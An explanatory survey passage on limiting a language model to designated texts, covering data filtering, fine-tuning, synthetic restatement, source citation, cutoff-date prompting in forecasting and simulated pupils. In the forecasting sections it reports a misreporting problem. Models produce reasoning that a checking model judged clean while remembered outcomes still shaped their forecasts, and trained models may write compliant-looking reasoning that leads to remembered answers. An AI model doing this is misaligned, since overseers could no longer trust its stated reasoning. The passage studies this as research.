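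Until someone runs that test, the safest plan for a bounded model is to keep as much general text as the boundary allows and remove only the facts that matter. Those facts must form a category narrow enough to filter for, perhaps "everything about valves" but not "everything that is not in this manual."

### Leaving out sites that refuse permission

Some developers restrict training text for legal reasons and not to limit what the model knows. Many websites use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages they may collect, and a growing number use it to turn away AI companies. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured what a model loses if its developer respects these refusals. They call the loss the *data compliance gap*:

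gap = score of the model trained on everything − score of the model trained only on permitted text

They started from FineWeb-Edu, the collection that Li and colleagues filtered, and removed every site that refused AI crawlers as of January 2025, which took out 8% of the tokens. They then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, one from the full collection and one from the permitted part.

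The model trained on permitted text averaged 42.8 across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and the other model averaged 42.5. The lead comes entirely from one test of pronouns, on which it scored 5 points higher. Without that test, it would be 0.3 points behind. Either way, removing the text that was not permitted made almost no difference to the average. A third model, trained without another 1,158 news publishers (about 4% of the remaining text), averaged 42.6.

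Much of the information on sites that refused permission also appears on other sites. Fan and colleagues searched for long passages that also appear in the *New York Times* and found them in 0.354% of documents in the full collection. After they removed the sites that refused, the figure was still 0.267%, often because another site had republished an article. The search would miss rewritten versions of the same news. On questions about facts from *Times* articles, the model trained on the full collection scored 28.9% and the model trained only on permitted sites scored 27.5%. Fan and colleagues interpret this as lost knowledge, but a difference of 14 questions in 1,000 could be chance.

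Medicine was the clearest exception. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without text from medical sites that had refused permission. Including that text raised the model's score from 61.4 to 63.0 on questions about biomedical research and from 44.5 to 46.9 on health and science claims. In a run with about a sixteenth as much training, it made almost no difference. A few large publishers supply much of the specialised medical text, so other sites are less able to replace it. The loss may only become visible once a model has learned the more common material.

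Excluding texts whose owners withhold permission therefore does little to limit a model's knowledge or harm its performance, because it removes some copies of a fact and leaves others. Li and colleagues, by contrast, tried to remove every page that taught a given concept. A newspaper that withdraws its articles can reduce the chance that a model will reproduce its sentences, but the model will probably still learn the facts they reported from other texts.

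## Adding the designated texts to a broadly trained model

A pump manual is far too short to teach a model a language, so the manual's owner would normally start with a broadly trained model and train it further on the manual. The model can then answer more questions about the pump without the manual in its prompt. But it also keeps most of what it learned in its earlier training, and nothing in an answer shows whether it came from the manual or from the web.

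### What further training changes

*Continued pretraining* trains an existing model on new text with the same task as before, predicting the next token. *Fine-tuning* is a looser term that also covers training on questions and answers. Both start from the existing weights and adjust them in small steps to make the new text more probable. Neither includes a step for finding and removing older facts.

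Many developers adjust only a small part of the model. A common method, LoRA, leaves a large table of weights *W* as it is and trains a correction made of two narrow tables, *B* and *A*:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a *rank* of 8, *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, so together they hold only 65,536. Anyone who has the files can delete the correction and recover the original broad model, with all its outside knowledge.

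Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, measured how much of the change consists of new facts. They trained three models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on up to a million abstracts of biomedical papers. They also had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts so that only one property changed. In one version, a study of kidney transplant patients became a study of painters who use grayscale. In others, the style became casual or turned into rap, or random swaps of biomedical terms made the facts wrong. For each property they calculated

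preference for the original = average loss on the rewritten texts − average loss on the originals

where loss is the model's surprise per token. They did the same with ordinary web pages to see what the models were forgetting.

As training went on, the models predicted the abstracts better and the web pages worse. Most of both changes came from topic and style, and only a small part from facts. The models learned topic and style quickly, much of it within the first 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts, and a correction with less than 0.1% as many weights as the model was enough to capture them. They learned facts slowly and needed many more adjustable weights to do so.

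A model trained on the pump manual is therefore likely to learn the manual's style before its contents. It might give the boiling point of water, or an invented pressure limit, in the same clipped style as a real specification, which would make it harder to recognise that the answer did not come from the manual.

The new preference for one topic probably does little to keep other topics out. Zhang and Wu found that this preference was strongest in the first ten or so tokens of a text, before anything has established the subject, and much weaker after a hundred. A technician's question about boiling water establishes the subject before the model starts to answer.

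### What the model forgets

Zhang and Wu also gave a 7-billion-parameter model general tests before and after training it on a million abstracts. How much it forgot depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model.

| Learning rate | MMLU (57 school and professional subjects) | ARC-Challenge (school science) | HellaSwag (everyday activities) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6% | 53.2% | 78.1% |
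| 0.000003 | 46.5% | 52.5% | 77.8% |
| 0.00001 | 45.0% | 50.0% | 76.9% |
| 0.00002 | 42.1% | 46.1% | 75.2% |

Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so even the most damaging setting left about four-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost facts, since it may just have become worse at answering questions. The medical gains were also small, with the average on six medical and biological parts of MMLU rising from 47.1% to 48.7%.

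Training a broadly trained model on the designated texts makes it forget some of what it learned earlier, but a developer can't use this to confine the model to those texts, because nothing limits the forgetting to outside facts. The same training that weakens the model's memory of geography can also weaken the reasoning it needs to explain the texts.

Developers usually try to prevent forgetting by *replay*, which means mixing general text from outside the designated set back into the training. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) made general text 10% of the mix in their smaller experiments. For larger collections they raised the learning rate thirtyfold, which damaged the model's existing abilities, and then used much more general text to restore them. In their largest test of this mixture, nearly half the training steps used general text.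 To their surprise, the added general text also restored the model's recall of the documents they wanted it to learn.

### Including the texts from the start

A developer who can afford pretraining can include the specialised text from the start. PubMedBERT, a small model from 2020, was trained only on biomedical abstracts. *BloombergGPT* (2023) introduced a much larger model for finance, trained on a mixture of financial and general text. According to *FinGPT* (2023), which describes a rival project, the Bloomberg model had about 50 billion parameters and cost an estimated $2.67 million to train on 708 billion tokens. The Bloomberg model clearly beat earlier models on financial tasks, but *FinGPT* points out that such a model soon goes out of date and is expensive to retrain.

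*Specialised pretraining* is a cheaper variant for a small collection. The developer mixes the collection into general pretraining text as a fixed small share, repeats it as often as necessary, and then fine-tunes on it as usual. The number of repetitions before fine-tuning is

passes = total tokens × share ÷ tokens in the collection

Experiments in 2026 applied this approach to chemistry, mathematical proofs and music in written notation, with about 300 million tokens of each. When one of these collections makes up 5% of 200 billion training tokens, the model is trained on it about 33 times. The comparison model also had 1 billion parameters, but was not trained on the specialised text until fine-tuning.

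| Collection | Reduction in loss on unseen text of the same kind | Saving in pretraining text for the same loss | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |

The reductions in loss were small, but for proofs the improvement was equivalent to more than tripling the model's size. The models that saw the designated texts during pretraining also forgot less. Both kinds of model predicted general text about equally well after pretraining, but fine-tuning made the comparison models worse at it because they had more to learn about the new material. Replaying general text during fine-tuning did not make up for introducing the designated texts late.

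The advantage depends on having enough specialised text. With 30 million tokens or fewer, long pretraining repeated the collection so often that the benefit shrank, and sometimes the repetition did harm. For 30 million tokens, it worked better to add the collection only in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining, at a share of 1%, or about seven passes. The same schedule gives a 3-million-token collection 67 passes, and the model still overfitted, learning the collection's wording but doing worse on unseen text. The school curriculum and legal code imagined earlier, at 15 and 40 million tokens, would therefore probably do better if added late. The pump manual is about a hundredth the size of the smallest collection tested.

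Even when the designated texts make up 5% of the training text, the other 95% comes from outside the collection. Because specialised pretraining preserves general knowledge better than late fine-tuning does, it is a good way to train a specialist model but does not help confine the model to the designated texts.

### Why a short text must be restated many times

A broad model learns a common fact from hundreds or thousands of different statements of it, but a manual may give the pressure limit only once. Training on that sentence repeatedly teaches the model to reproduce its wording more than to use the fact. Models trained on "A is B" often fail when a question starts from B, which is called the *reversal curse*. For example, a model could learn to complete "The maximum pressure is" with "6 bar" and still fail to answer what 6 bar refers to.

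Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, tested ways of adding texts to a broadly trained model. They used 265 articles and short books, totaling about 1.3 million tokens, and 4,609 multiple-choice questions about them. Without the texts, Llama 3 8B answered 39.5% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. Continued pretraining on the texts themselves lowered its score. Yang and colleagues suspect that so much training on a narrow set of texts damaged the model's general English, and that each fact appeared in too few forms for the model to learn it. Training on repeated paraphrases scaled poorly, because an article can be reworded in only a limited number of ways.

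Their own method, EntiGraph, produces more variety. GPT-4 Turbo first lists the people, places, objects and concepts in a document, then writes about how they are related there, taking many combinations of two or three. If the pump manual had 30 such items, GPT-4 Turbo could write about 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. EntiGraph generated 455 million tokens from the 1.3 million tokens of articles. Training on these raised the model's closed-book score to 56.2%, and each doubling of the synthetic text added a roughly similar amount.

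It seems odd that a model should learn more from text that adds no facts. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which a document states some links between items and training memorises only the links it is shown. Suppose one page of the manual says that the relief valve opens at 6 bar, and another that the motor stops when the relief valve opens. A model might learn both without learning that the motor stops at 6 bar. EntiGraph can write the third statement out. After *t* rounds of writing, the share of links that the model knows is approximately

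*p* + *C* × (1 − Σ *μ*ₖ(1 − *a*ₖ)ᵗ)

Here *p* is the share of links that the document states directly, and *C* sets how many more can be deduced from it. Some links are easier to produce than others, so *a*ₖ is the chance that a round of writing produces a given link of type *k*, and *μ*ₖ is the proportion of links of that type. Easy links appear first, so the curve rises quickly, then levels off when the synthetic text has covered everything that follows from the document. This formula fits the measured accuracy closely.

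In practice, a broadly trained model writes the synthetic text, so the text may contain more than the document implies, unlike in the simplified model. Yang and colleagues include the source document in every request to keep GPT-4 Turbo faithful to it, but an essay on how a valve relates to a pressure limit could easily include a general remark about valves. The developer would then be training the model on an outside fact as if it came from the manual.

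### Closed-book answers compared with supplied text

Three later projects tried other ways of restating documents. In Lin and colleagues' Active Reading, a model proposed ways of studying each document, such as a timeline for a historical period, and then wrote training text using each one. For *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same seven prompts for every document, including one for a case study and one for a teacher's explanation, and instructed the model to keep strictly to the source. For *Data Quality over Capacity*, Figuerola Hurtado (2026) trained a LoRA correction for a small version of Google's Gemma 4 on passages, paraphrases, and questions with short answers.

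The table compares each trained model with the model it started from. In the last column, the starting model has no further training but has relevant text in its input.

| Method and test | Before training, no text | After training, no text | Before training, text supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntiGraph, articles and short books | 39.5% | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| SPA, 200 Wikipedia passages | 31.3% | 91.3% | 91.4% |
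| Active Reading, obscure facts from Wikipedia | 7.4% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Active Reading, company financial reports | 6.0% | 26.8% | 44.4% |
| Figuerola Hurtado, 15 documents | about 0% | 84.2% | 65.6% |

On Yang and colleagues' articles, SPA reached 57.0%, slightly above EntiGraph, although it used a cheaper model to write the synthetic text. SPA's result on the Wikipedia passages required 120 million tokens of synthetic text, about 4,000 times their length.

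These results are a large improvement on plain fine-tuning. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) describes earlier work in which retrieval was more effective. But the last column depends on how well a fairly small model uses the documents it is given. When Lin and colleagues gave the same documents to a 70-billion-parameter Llama, it scored 90.6% on the Wikipedia facts and 57.4% on the financial reports. GPT-4 answered 86.1% of the questions about the articles with the article and 51.3% without it.

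The score of 84.2% against 65.6% is the weakest evidence in the table that training can beat supplied text. Figuerola Hurtado's scoring program checks for a match with a short reference answer. The corrected model had learned during training to give answers of that kind, while the untrained reader tended to paraphrase. Figuerola Hurtado acknowledges this, and also that each result comes from a single training run.

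Whether a specialist model beats a general one also depends on the question. Lin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of rewritten Wikipedia, mixed with an equal amount of general text. It scored 23.5% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, against 17.1% for a general Llama model with 405 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, which asks about better-known facts, the Llama model scored 82.7% and the smaller model 68.5%. On finance questions, a large general model with the right report in its input did about twice as well as the small specialist model trained on the reports.

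Recall falls as the collection grows. In Figuerola Hurtado's tests, a model with a correction of rank 64 recalled 71.1% of the answers from 25 documents but only 50.0% of those from 50 documents. Doubling the rank raised recall on the 50 documents to 64.0%. Even a model with good average recall will miss some specifications, and a technician can't tell which ones.

### An answer with no mark of its source

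After this kind of training, the model may tell the technician that the pump's maximum pressure is 6 bar and that water boils at 100 °C. The first fact comes from the manual and the second from the web, but the model produces both from the same weights and in the same form. For the valve, the training text contains both the manual's "anticlockwise" and the general "clockwise", so the model could confidently give either answer. If the manual were in the input, an operator could compare the answer with a passage, but closed-book answering provides none.

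The training has increased the model's *coverage*, because it can now answer questions about this pump that it would have got wrong before. The model can still answer questions about everything else, so the training has not confined it to the designated texts.

A developer might ask the model to name its source, but *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) points out that standard pretraining does not prepare a model to do this. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried to teach a 7-billion-parameter model to name its sources from memory. Their collection included RepliQA, a set of invented documents written after the model's original training, so the model could not have seen them before.

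The simplest method was to add each document's title to the end of every chunk of its text. After training, only 2.4% of the model's citations for questions about the invented documents named the right document. A more elaborate method also trained the model on synthetic questions about named documents and on answers that cite their sources. This took seven times as much text as the original collection and raised the figure to 24.4%. The program let the model cite only existing titles, so every incorrect citation named an existing document. When Huang and colleagues trained a model on the invented documents alone, 46.7% of its citations were correct.

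Memorising documents did not help the model identify the sources of its own answers. After more training passes over documents with their titles attached, the model named the right title from a full document 74.6% of the time, up from 27.0%. But when given a question and its own answer, it named the right title only 6.0% of the time, down from 7.8%.

A correct answer is also weak evidence of its source. Before any training on the invented documents, the model got 24.2% of the questions about them right, presumably by guessing plausible details. Training on the documents with titles added raised this only to 24.8%. As the earlier example of Berlin showed, the model can also give a correct citation for an answer it took from somewhere else.

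Training can teach such a model to decline some questions. Figuerola Hurtado's test included questions about facts absent from the training text, which the model was supposed to decline. The model scored 84.2% on answerable questions and 85.7% overall, so it must have correctly declined more than 85% of the others. But declining to give a detail the model never learned is easier than declining to give one it knows well, so a model could pass this test and still tell the technician the temperature at which water boils.

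Further training is more useful alongside supplied text than in place of it. Yang and colleagues' EntiGraph-trained model scored 62.6% with retrieved passages and 56.2% without them, while the model without that training scored 60.4% with passages. An operator can also check the answer against the retrieved passages.

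## Telling a broad model to ignore what it knows

Further training leaves most of a broad model's outside knowledge in place, so an operator may simply tell the model not to use it. This takes almost no effort, and it can be done with commercial models whose weights the operator can't change. The most direct tests come from forecasting, where the boundary is a cutoff date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, by Li and colleagues, defines *simulated ignorance* as the state of a model that has learned about an event but has been told to disregard it, and *true ignorance* as the state of a model whose training text predates the event. Models trained from scratch with a cutoff, such as the twelve in *DatedGPT* (2026), are truly ignorant of later events if no later text leaked into their training data.

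### Forecasting events that have already happened

A researcher who tests a model's forecasts on future events has to wait months for the outcomes. Testing on past events would give results at once, but only if the model could ignore what it knows about them.

Li and colleagues gave nine models up to 477 yes/no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. They describe 201 of the questions as settled before every model's cutoff and the other 276 as settled after every model's cutoff. They asked the questions with and without an instruction to use only knowledge available before 1 January 2023.

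They graded the forecasts by *Brier score*. If a model gives an event the probability *p*, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not,

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The models did better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, and the instruction closed only 48% of that gap. If it had worked, it would have closed all of it. The remaining gap averaged 0.086 for the three models trained to reason at length before answering and 0.064 for the other six.

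The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress. Even closing the whole gap would not prove that the model had ignored what it knew, because a model that remembers an outcome could make its forecast worse by about the right amount.

### Whether the later questions are harder

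The gap could instead have arisen because the later events were harder for anyone to predict. Li and colleagues checked this against forecasts that Metaculus users made in the first two weeks of each question. The users scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, a difference of 0.011. Li and colleagues compare this with a difference of 0.13 for the models, which appears to be the gap without the instruction. With the instruction, the models' average gap was about 0.07, so harder questions could explain roughly 15% of it.

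This check doesn't account for how far ahead the model has to forecast. Metaculus users forecast with the news of their own day, while an obedient model would have to forecast everything from what was known at the end of 2022. Even a perfectly obedient model should therefore do worse on questions about 2025 than on questions about 2023.

Comparing two models on the same questions avoids both problems. Questions settled in the last quarter of 2024 fall before DeepSeek-V3.2's training cutoff but after GPT-5.1's, which was in September. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. DeepSeek's lead does not come from being the better forecaster overall, since it scored 0.23 to GPT-5.1's 0.21 on questions settled after both cutoffs. Each model's scores also worsened sharply at its own cutoff rather than at a shared date.

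A subtler objection is that DeepSeek's training data may have covered more of the background to these events without including the outcomes. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* shows how large this effect can be. It reports forecasts by five leading models on questions settled at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so the answers could not have been in their training data. Four still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions, by as much as 0.061, which is nearly the whole difference between DeepSeek and GPT-5.1.

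This weakens the claim that DeepSeek recalled particular outcomes, but it doesn't show that the instruction worked, because the instruction excluded everything after 2022, including background. If both models had followed it, DeepSeek's later cutoff would have given it no advantage.

It is less clear how often current models recall outcomes. The same paper tested for a sudden change in scores at each model's cutoff, using other models to allow for background knowledge. It found a change of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 but no significant change for DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6 or GPT-5.4. These tests could have missed changes smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11. Li and colleagues report changes of 0.13 and 0.17 for their two models. The tests should have detected changes that large, so the amount of recall probably varies with the model and the questions.

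Official cutoff dates may be inaccurate, which adds some uncertainty to all these comparisons. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, examined a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. It may have guessed, because the press was already discussing a visit in October. But if models know some events from after their official cutoffs, their scores under "true ignorance" are too good and the real gap is larger than measured.

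### Changing only the date

Eliseev and Seleznev, two economists at the Bank of Russia, tested the instruction without comparing different events. In *Fake Date Tests* (2026), they gave models economic figures and asked for a forecast. In one prompt, they told the model that today was 15 May 2005, barred it from using any knowledge from after 15 May 2002 except the figures provided, and asked for the US central bank's interest rate a year ahead. The figures were an interest rate of 3.0%, growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%.

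Kimi-K2 replied with an explanation "based only on information available through 15 May 2002". It reasoned from the bank's behaviour in the 1990s that the rate would rise in steps of a quarter of a point, and forecast 5.0%, which was the actual rate on 15 May 2006. The explanation is sensible, so we can't tell from this answer alone whether the model worked out the figure or remembered it.

Eliseev and Seleznev therefore asked for the same forecast many times, and then again with today's date moved to well after the model's release. They left the figures and the 2002 cutoff unchanged. A model that ignored everything after 2002 would not use what it had learned about 2006 in either case, so its forecasts should have about the same distribution with both dates. The distributions differed for every model they tested.

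An honest forecaster might also answer differently for a distant date, because a rule learned in the 1990s is less reliable 30 years later than three years later. A failed test is therefore a strong warning, but it doesn't measure how much the model remembered. Eliseev and Seleznev acknowledge that passing wouldn't prove that the model remembered nothing.

### Clean reasoning with a leaked answer

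An operator may not be able to catch leaks by reading the model's reasoning. Li and colleagues asked the models to reason in writing before forecasting, and had GPT-4o check the reasoning for anything nobody could have known before 2023. With the cutoff instruction, GPT-4o judged more than 98% of it clean, and human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 94% of a sample of 36. But the gap between earlier and later questions was no smaller than when the models answered directly. It was 0.097 for the models trained to reason, whose written reasoning was slightly cleaner, and 0.067 for the others.

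Only some leaks can be identified from the text. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to forecast whether any country would join NATO in 2023, it wrote that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified, which happened in March 2023, and gave a probability of 100%. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a historical rate of 10–20% but gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024. The lower figure may come from training data showing that there was no ceasefire, or just from an estimate that this war was harder to stop than most.

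Li and colleagues contrast this with the same model's poor forecast of a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon, which they present as an event the model could not have known about. This contrast is weak evidence because the ceasefire began in November 2024, before the January 2025 cutoff they list for the model, and the model's reasoning cites a report from 25 November. The difference in average scores is much better evidence than these pairs of examples.

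A faint memory can improve a score without leaving any trace in the explanation. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* models this as a pull towards the true outcome:

*p* = (1 − *w*) × honest forecast + *w* × outcome

If memory moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way toward the actual outcome, it multiplies the error by (1 − *w*) and the Brier score by (1 − *w*)². Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would have given a 40% chance to an event that happened, which scores 0.36. If memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, it becomes 70% and scores 0.09. This is three-quarters of the possible improvement, but 70% still looks like a cautious forecast.

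The paper also tested this with two copies of one model. Both trained on the same news-style documents, except that only one copy's documents included the outcomes. A single document with the outcome improved the forecast on that question by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. The formula predicted the improvement fairly well except on the hardest questions, where it overestimated the improvement.

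The influence of what a model already knows is hard to remove by instruction because of how the model learned it. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) points out that training text often contains both a news story and later articles about how the market reacted to it. A model can therefore learn that a company announced a loan and that its shares then rose, without separating the two facts.

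Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured the leaks that do appear in written reasoning. They split each explanation into separate claims, checked when each became public, and estimated how much it changed the forecast. Their measure is

leakage = influence of the claims from after the cutoff ÷ influence of all claims

When the models were given only a date instruction, leakage on events before their cutoffs was 5.2% for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi-K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. Leakage on events after the cutoffs, which the models could not have remembered, was 0.2% to 0.6%, mostly because the models invented claims with late dates.

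When the models also reviewed their own reasoning for violations, leakage fell to between 0.8% and 1.7%. Their accuracy on the earlier events changed by at most 0.6 points out of 100. Either the deleted claims contributed little, or the models kept using what they knew without stating it. The results are consistent with both explanations, but the second fits what Li and colleagues found.

A search tool limited to older pages raised leakage to between 4.7% and 13.1%. Some web pages have wrong dates, and others change after publication. Paleka and colleagues add that a search engine's ranking can also leak later information. Their search for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 returned results on US electoral politics, although that association dates from January 2021.

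### Facts, word meanings and consequences

Forecasts only indirectly measure whether a model ignores what it knows, because nobody knows what a model without that knowledge would have answered. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote questions for which the cutoff implies a definite answer, and tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B on them.

| Type of question | Example | Answer under the cutoff | Average success |
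|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fact (675 questions) | Who is the US president? (2022) | Joe Biden | 82.5% |
| Word meaning (303) | What does "TikTok" mean? (about 2010) | The ticking of a clock | 70.0% |
| Causally linked event (689) | In which year were the Tokyo Olympics held? (2018) | 2020, as planned | 19.2% |

The last type is hard because the question doesn't mention the event that the model has to ignore. To answer 2020, the model must notice that the Covid pandemic delayed the Games to 2021, and that nobody in 2018 knew about the pandemic.

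Some of the scoring is lenient. For facts and causally linked events, the model chose between two options, and Gao and colleagues counted a success if the instruction changed its answer. For word meanings, they counted a success if the definition was closer to the old meaning than the model's usual definition was, so 70.0% is not the share of correct definitions.

The questions on causally linked events also contain at least one mistake. One question, with a cutoff of 2010, asks which country hosted the 2015 Africa Cup of Nations. The expected answer is Morocco, which Equatorial Guinea replaced as host shortly before the tournament began. But African football's governing body did not choose Morocco until January 2011, so a model that obeyed the cutoff could not have known that Morocco was the planned host.

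*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tried to improve the results with two additions to the prompt. In *self-recall*, the model first states in one sentence that its knowledge stops at the cutoff. In *question-recall*, it first writes a sentence about relevant facts from before the cutoff, including their years. The paper compares these with the common instruction to "think step by step". The table shows success on the causally linked events.

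| Model | Cutoff instruction only | With "think step by step" | With self-recall, then question-recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

The recall sentences raised success by 9 to 20 points. GPT-4o started at 50.5%, far above the 14% to 20% that Gao and colleagues report for it, because the two teams used different tests. Asai and colleagues offered four options, required the right one, and kept only questions that all their models could answer without a cutoff. Their percentages therefore aren't comparable with the earlier ones, though the gains within their table are meaningful.

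Asai and colleagues also built a test from 900 historical events, with cutoffs up to nine years before each event. Llama had to say whether an event with a given name had ever occurred. It answered correctly 72.0% of the time with the basic instruction, 82.2% with "think step by step" and 89.5% with both recall sentences. The correct answer was always "no", so a model that denied every event would have scored 100%. Without events from before the cutoff, the test can't show whether the model was respecting the date or had just become more likely to say no.

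A correct final answer doesn't show that the model set the knowledge aside either. In one of Asai and colleagues' examples, a model prompted to act as if its knowledge stopped at the end of 2020 was asked whether El Salvador uses Bitcoin as legal tender. Thinking step by step, it wrote that the country's legislature had voted for this on 9 June 2021, added that it had no information about events after 2020, and answered "No", which counts as a success. Asai and colleagues warn that their prompts cannot guarantee true forgetting.

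### Models that play schoolchildren

A model that plays a pupil has to set aside skills, whereas a cutoff excludes only facts. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared models with 2,359 Norwegian children in grades 4 to 6 on reading comprehension tests with 750 questions about 156 texts. They prompted each model to answer as a typical pupil of 10 or 11 who "may not always answer correctly".

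The children in the comparison group answered 69% of their questions correctly on average, while the six models answered between 96% and 99% correctly. The models' scores also showed almost none of the spread between strong and weak readers. As a result, the children's distribution of scores was closer to that of random guessing, which got only 38% right, than to that of any model.

Balog and Bakken tried two simple remedies, and both failed. They told two models to act like a below-average pupil, but one largely ignored this. They also changed correct answers to wrong ones at random until the average score matched the children's, but the mistakes fell on the wrong questions because random changes are no more likely to affect hard questions than easy ones.

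Taking information away worked better. In Balog and Bakken's main method, the model reads the text and writes down at most four facts. The program then removes the text, and the model answers from those facts alone. This narrowed the gap with the children's average from 27–30 points to 3–13. Choosing the facts at random worked about as well as letting the model select the most important ones, so the benefit came mainly from the limit. The method still doesn't reproduce how children read. Question difficulty for the models and for the children had a correlation of at most 0.38, compared with 0.90 between two groups of children.

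*The Imperfect Learner* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) similarly gives a simulated pupil a record of what it has studied, with gradual forgetting. In the paper's example, an ordinary prompted model correctly answers a science question above its supposed level, while the version with the record hesitates and guesses.

### Leaks in conversation

Trainee teachers need a simulated pupil that keeps the same misunderstanding through a whole conversation. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied such pupils at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a US testing organisation. They call knowledge or skill beyond what the pupil should have *competence leakage*.

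One pupil, Raphael, always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column, so if he has 325 apples and gives away 30, he should say that 315 are left. The model playing him instead gave the correct answer, 295. In another case it explained his mistake to the teacher, although he isn't supposed to notice it.

Xu and colleagues examined 130 conversations with 3,339 replies from simulated pupils. They chose only conversations with at least one violation, so the study doesn't measure how often violations happen overall. In the subtraction and science tasks, most violations came from the pupil using knowledge or methods it should have lacked.

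Xu and colleagues then recreated situations in which GPT-5.3-chat had shown too much competence, to see whether it would do so again. They asked the teacher's question on its own, put the earlier conversation in the model's instructions, replayed that conversation turn by turn, or had the model write new replies for its side.

| Task | Question alone | Conversation in instructions | Conversation replayed | Conversation regenerated |
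|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 61.7% | 90.0% | 88.3% | 70.0% |
| Science | 21.6% | 47.1% | 37.3% | 33.3% |

Violations recurred more often in all three kinds of conversation. Xu and colleagues chose conversations in which the model had already failed, which may explain part of the increase. Repeating them restores the conditions of the failure, and an earlier slip in the transcript may make another more likely. The increase is smaller in the regenerated conversations, which are better evidence because the model writes its own earlier replies. The grading was also imperfect, since human reviewers agreed with the AI judges' majority on only 81% of about 200 sampled replies. Still, a developer who tests a simulated pupil only with single questions will probably underestimate how often it leaks.

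### When capability and reasoning help

These studies disagree about whether more capable models, or models that reason for longer, are better at ignoring what they know. Much of the disagreement comes from their different definitions of success.

| Study | What the model has to do | Effect of capability or reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Forecast no better than a model that lacks the knowledge | Models trained to reason benefit more from leaked knowledge |
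| Gao and colleagues | Choose the answer that fits an earlier date | On causally linked events, reasoning models succeed 48–72% of the time and others 13–20% |
| Asai and colleagues | Choose the answer that fits an earlier date | "Think step by step" halves GPT-4o's success on causally linked events but helps Llama deny historical events |
| Balog and Bakken | Make as many mistakes as real pupils | More capable models are less realistic |
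| Xu and colleagues | Follow a mistaken method set out in the prompt | More capable models generally leak less, but high reasoning effort leads to slightly more leaks in conversation |

Capability helps when the instruction implies a particular answer, because the model can use everything it knows to work out that answer. A model that knows about the pandemic can reason that someone in 2018 did not, and answer 2020. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) uses this by asking a model to predict what a pupil will do rather than play the pupil. To predict that a pupil will wrongly average two speeds, the model has to know how to calculate average speed and where this pupil goes wrong.

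Capability doesn't help when no rule specifies the answer, such as how far to lower a probability the model remembers to be right, or which reading questions a ten-year-old would miss. In these cases, a model that knows more has more to suppress. Yuan and colleagues make the same point about simulated pupils, whose reasoning still reflects expert methods that the model cannot "unknow". Li and colleagues suspect that training adds to the problem, because it rewards both correct answers and reasoning that appears to follow instructions. A model that remembers an outcome can earn both rewards by writing reasoning that looks compliant and leads to that outcome.

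Reasoning in writing has mixed effects because it can bring up either the rule or the forbidden fact. Asai and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o did worse when reasoning step by step because it wrote down later events and then relied on them. Their recall sentences leave much less room for this. The reasoning models in Gao and colleagues' test learned to reason through long training, which may make them better at applying the cutoff to what they recall. *TEMPO* (2026) proposes to train that skill directly, using rewards to teach a model which evidence it may use for a given date. Deleting knowledge would not work here because a fact that is forbidden for one question may be legitimate for the next.

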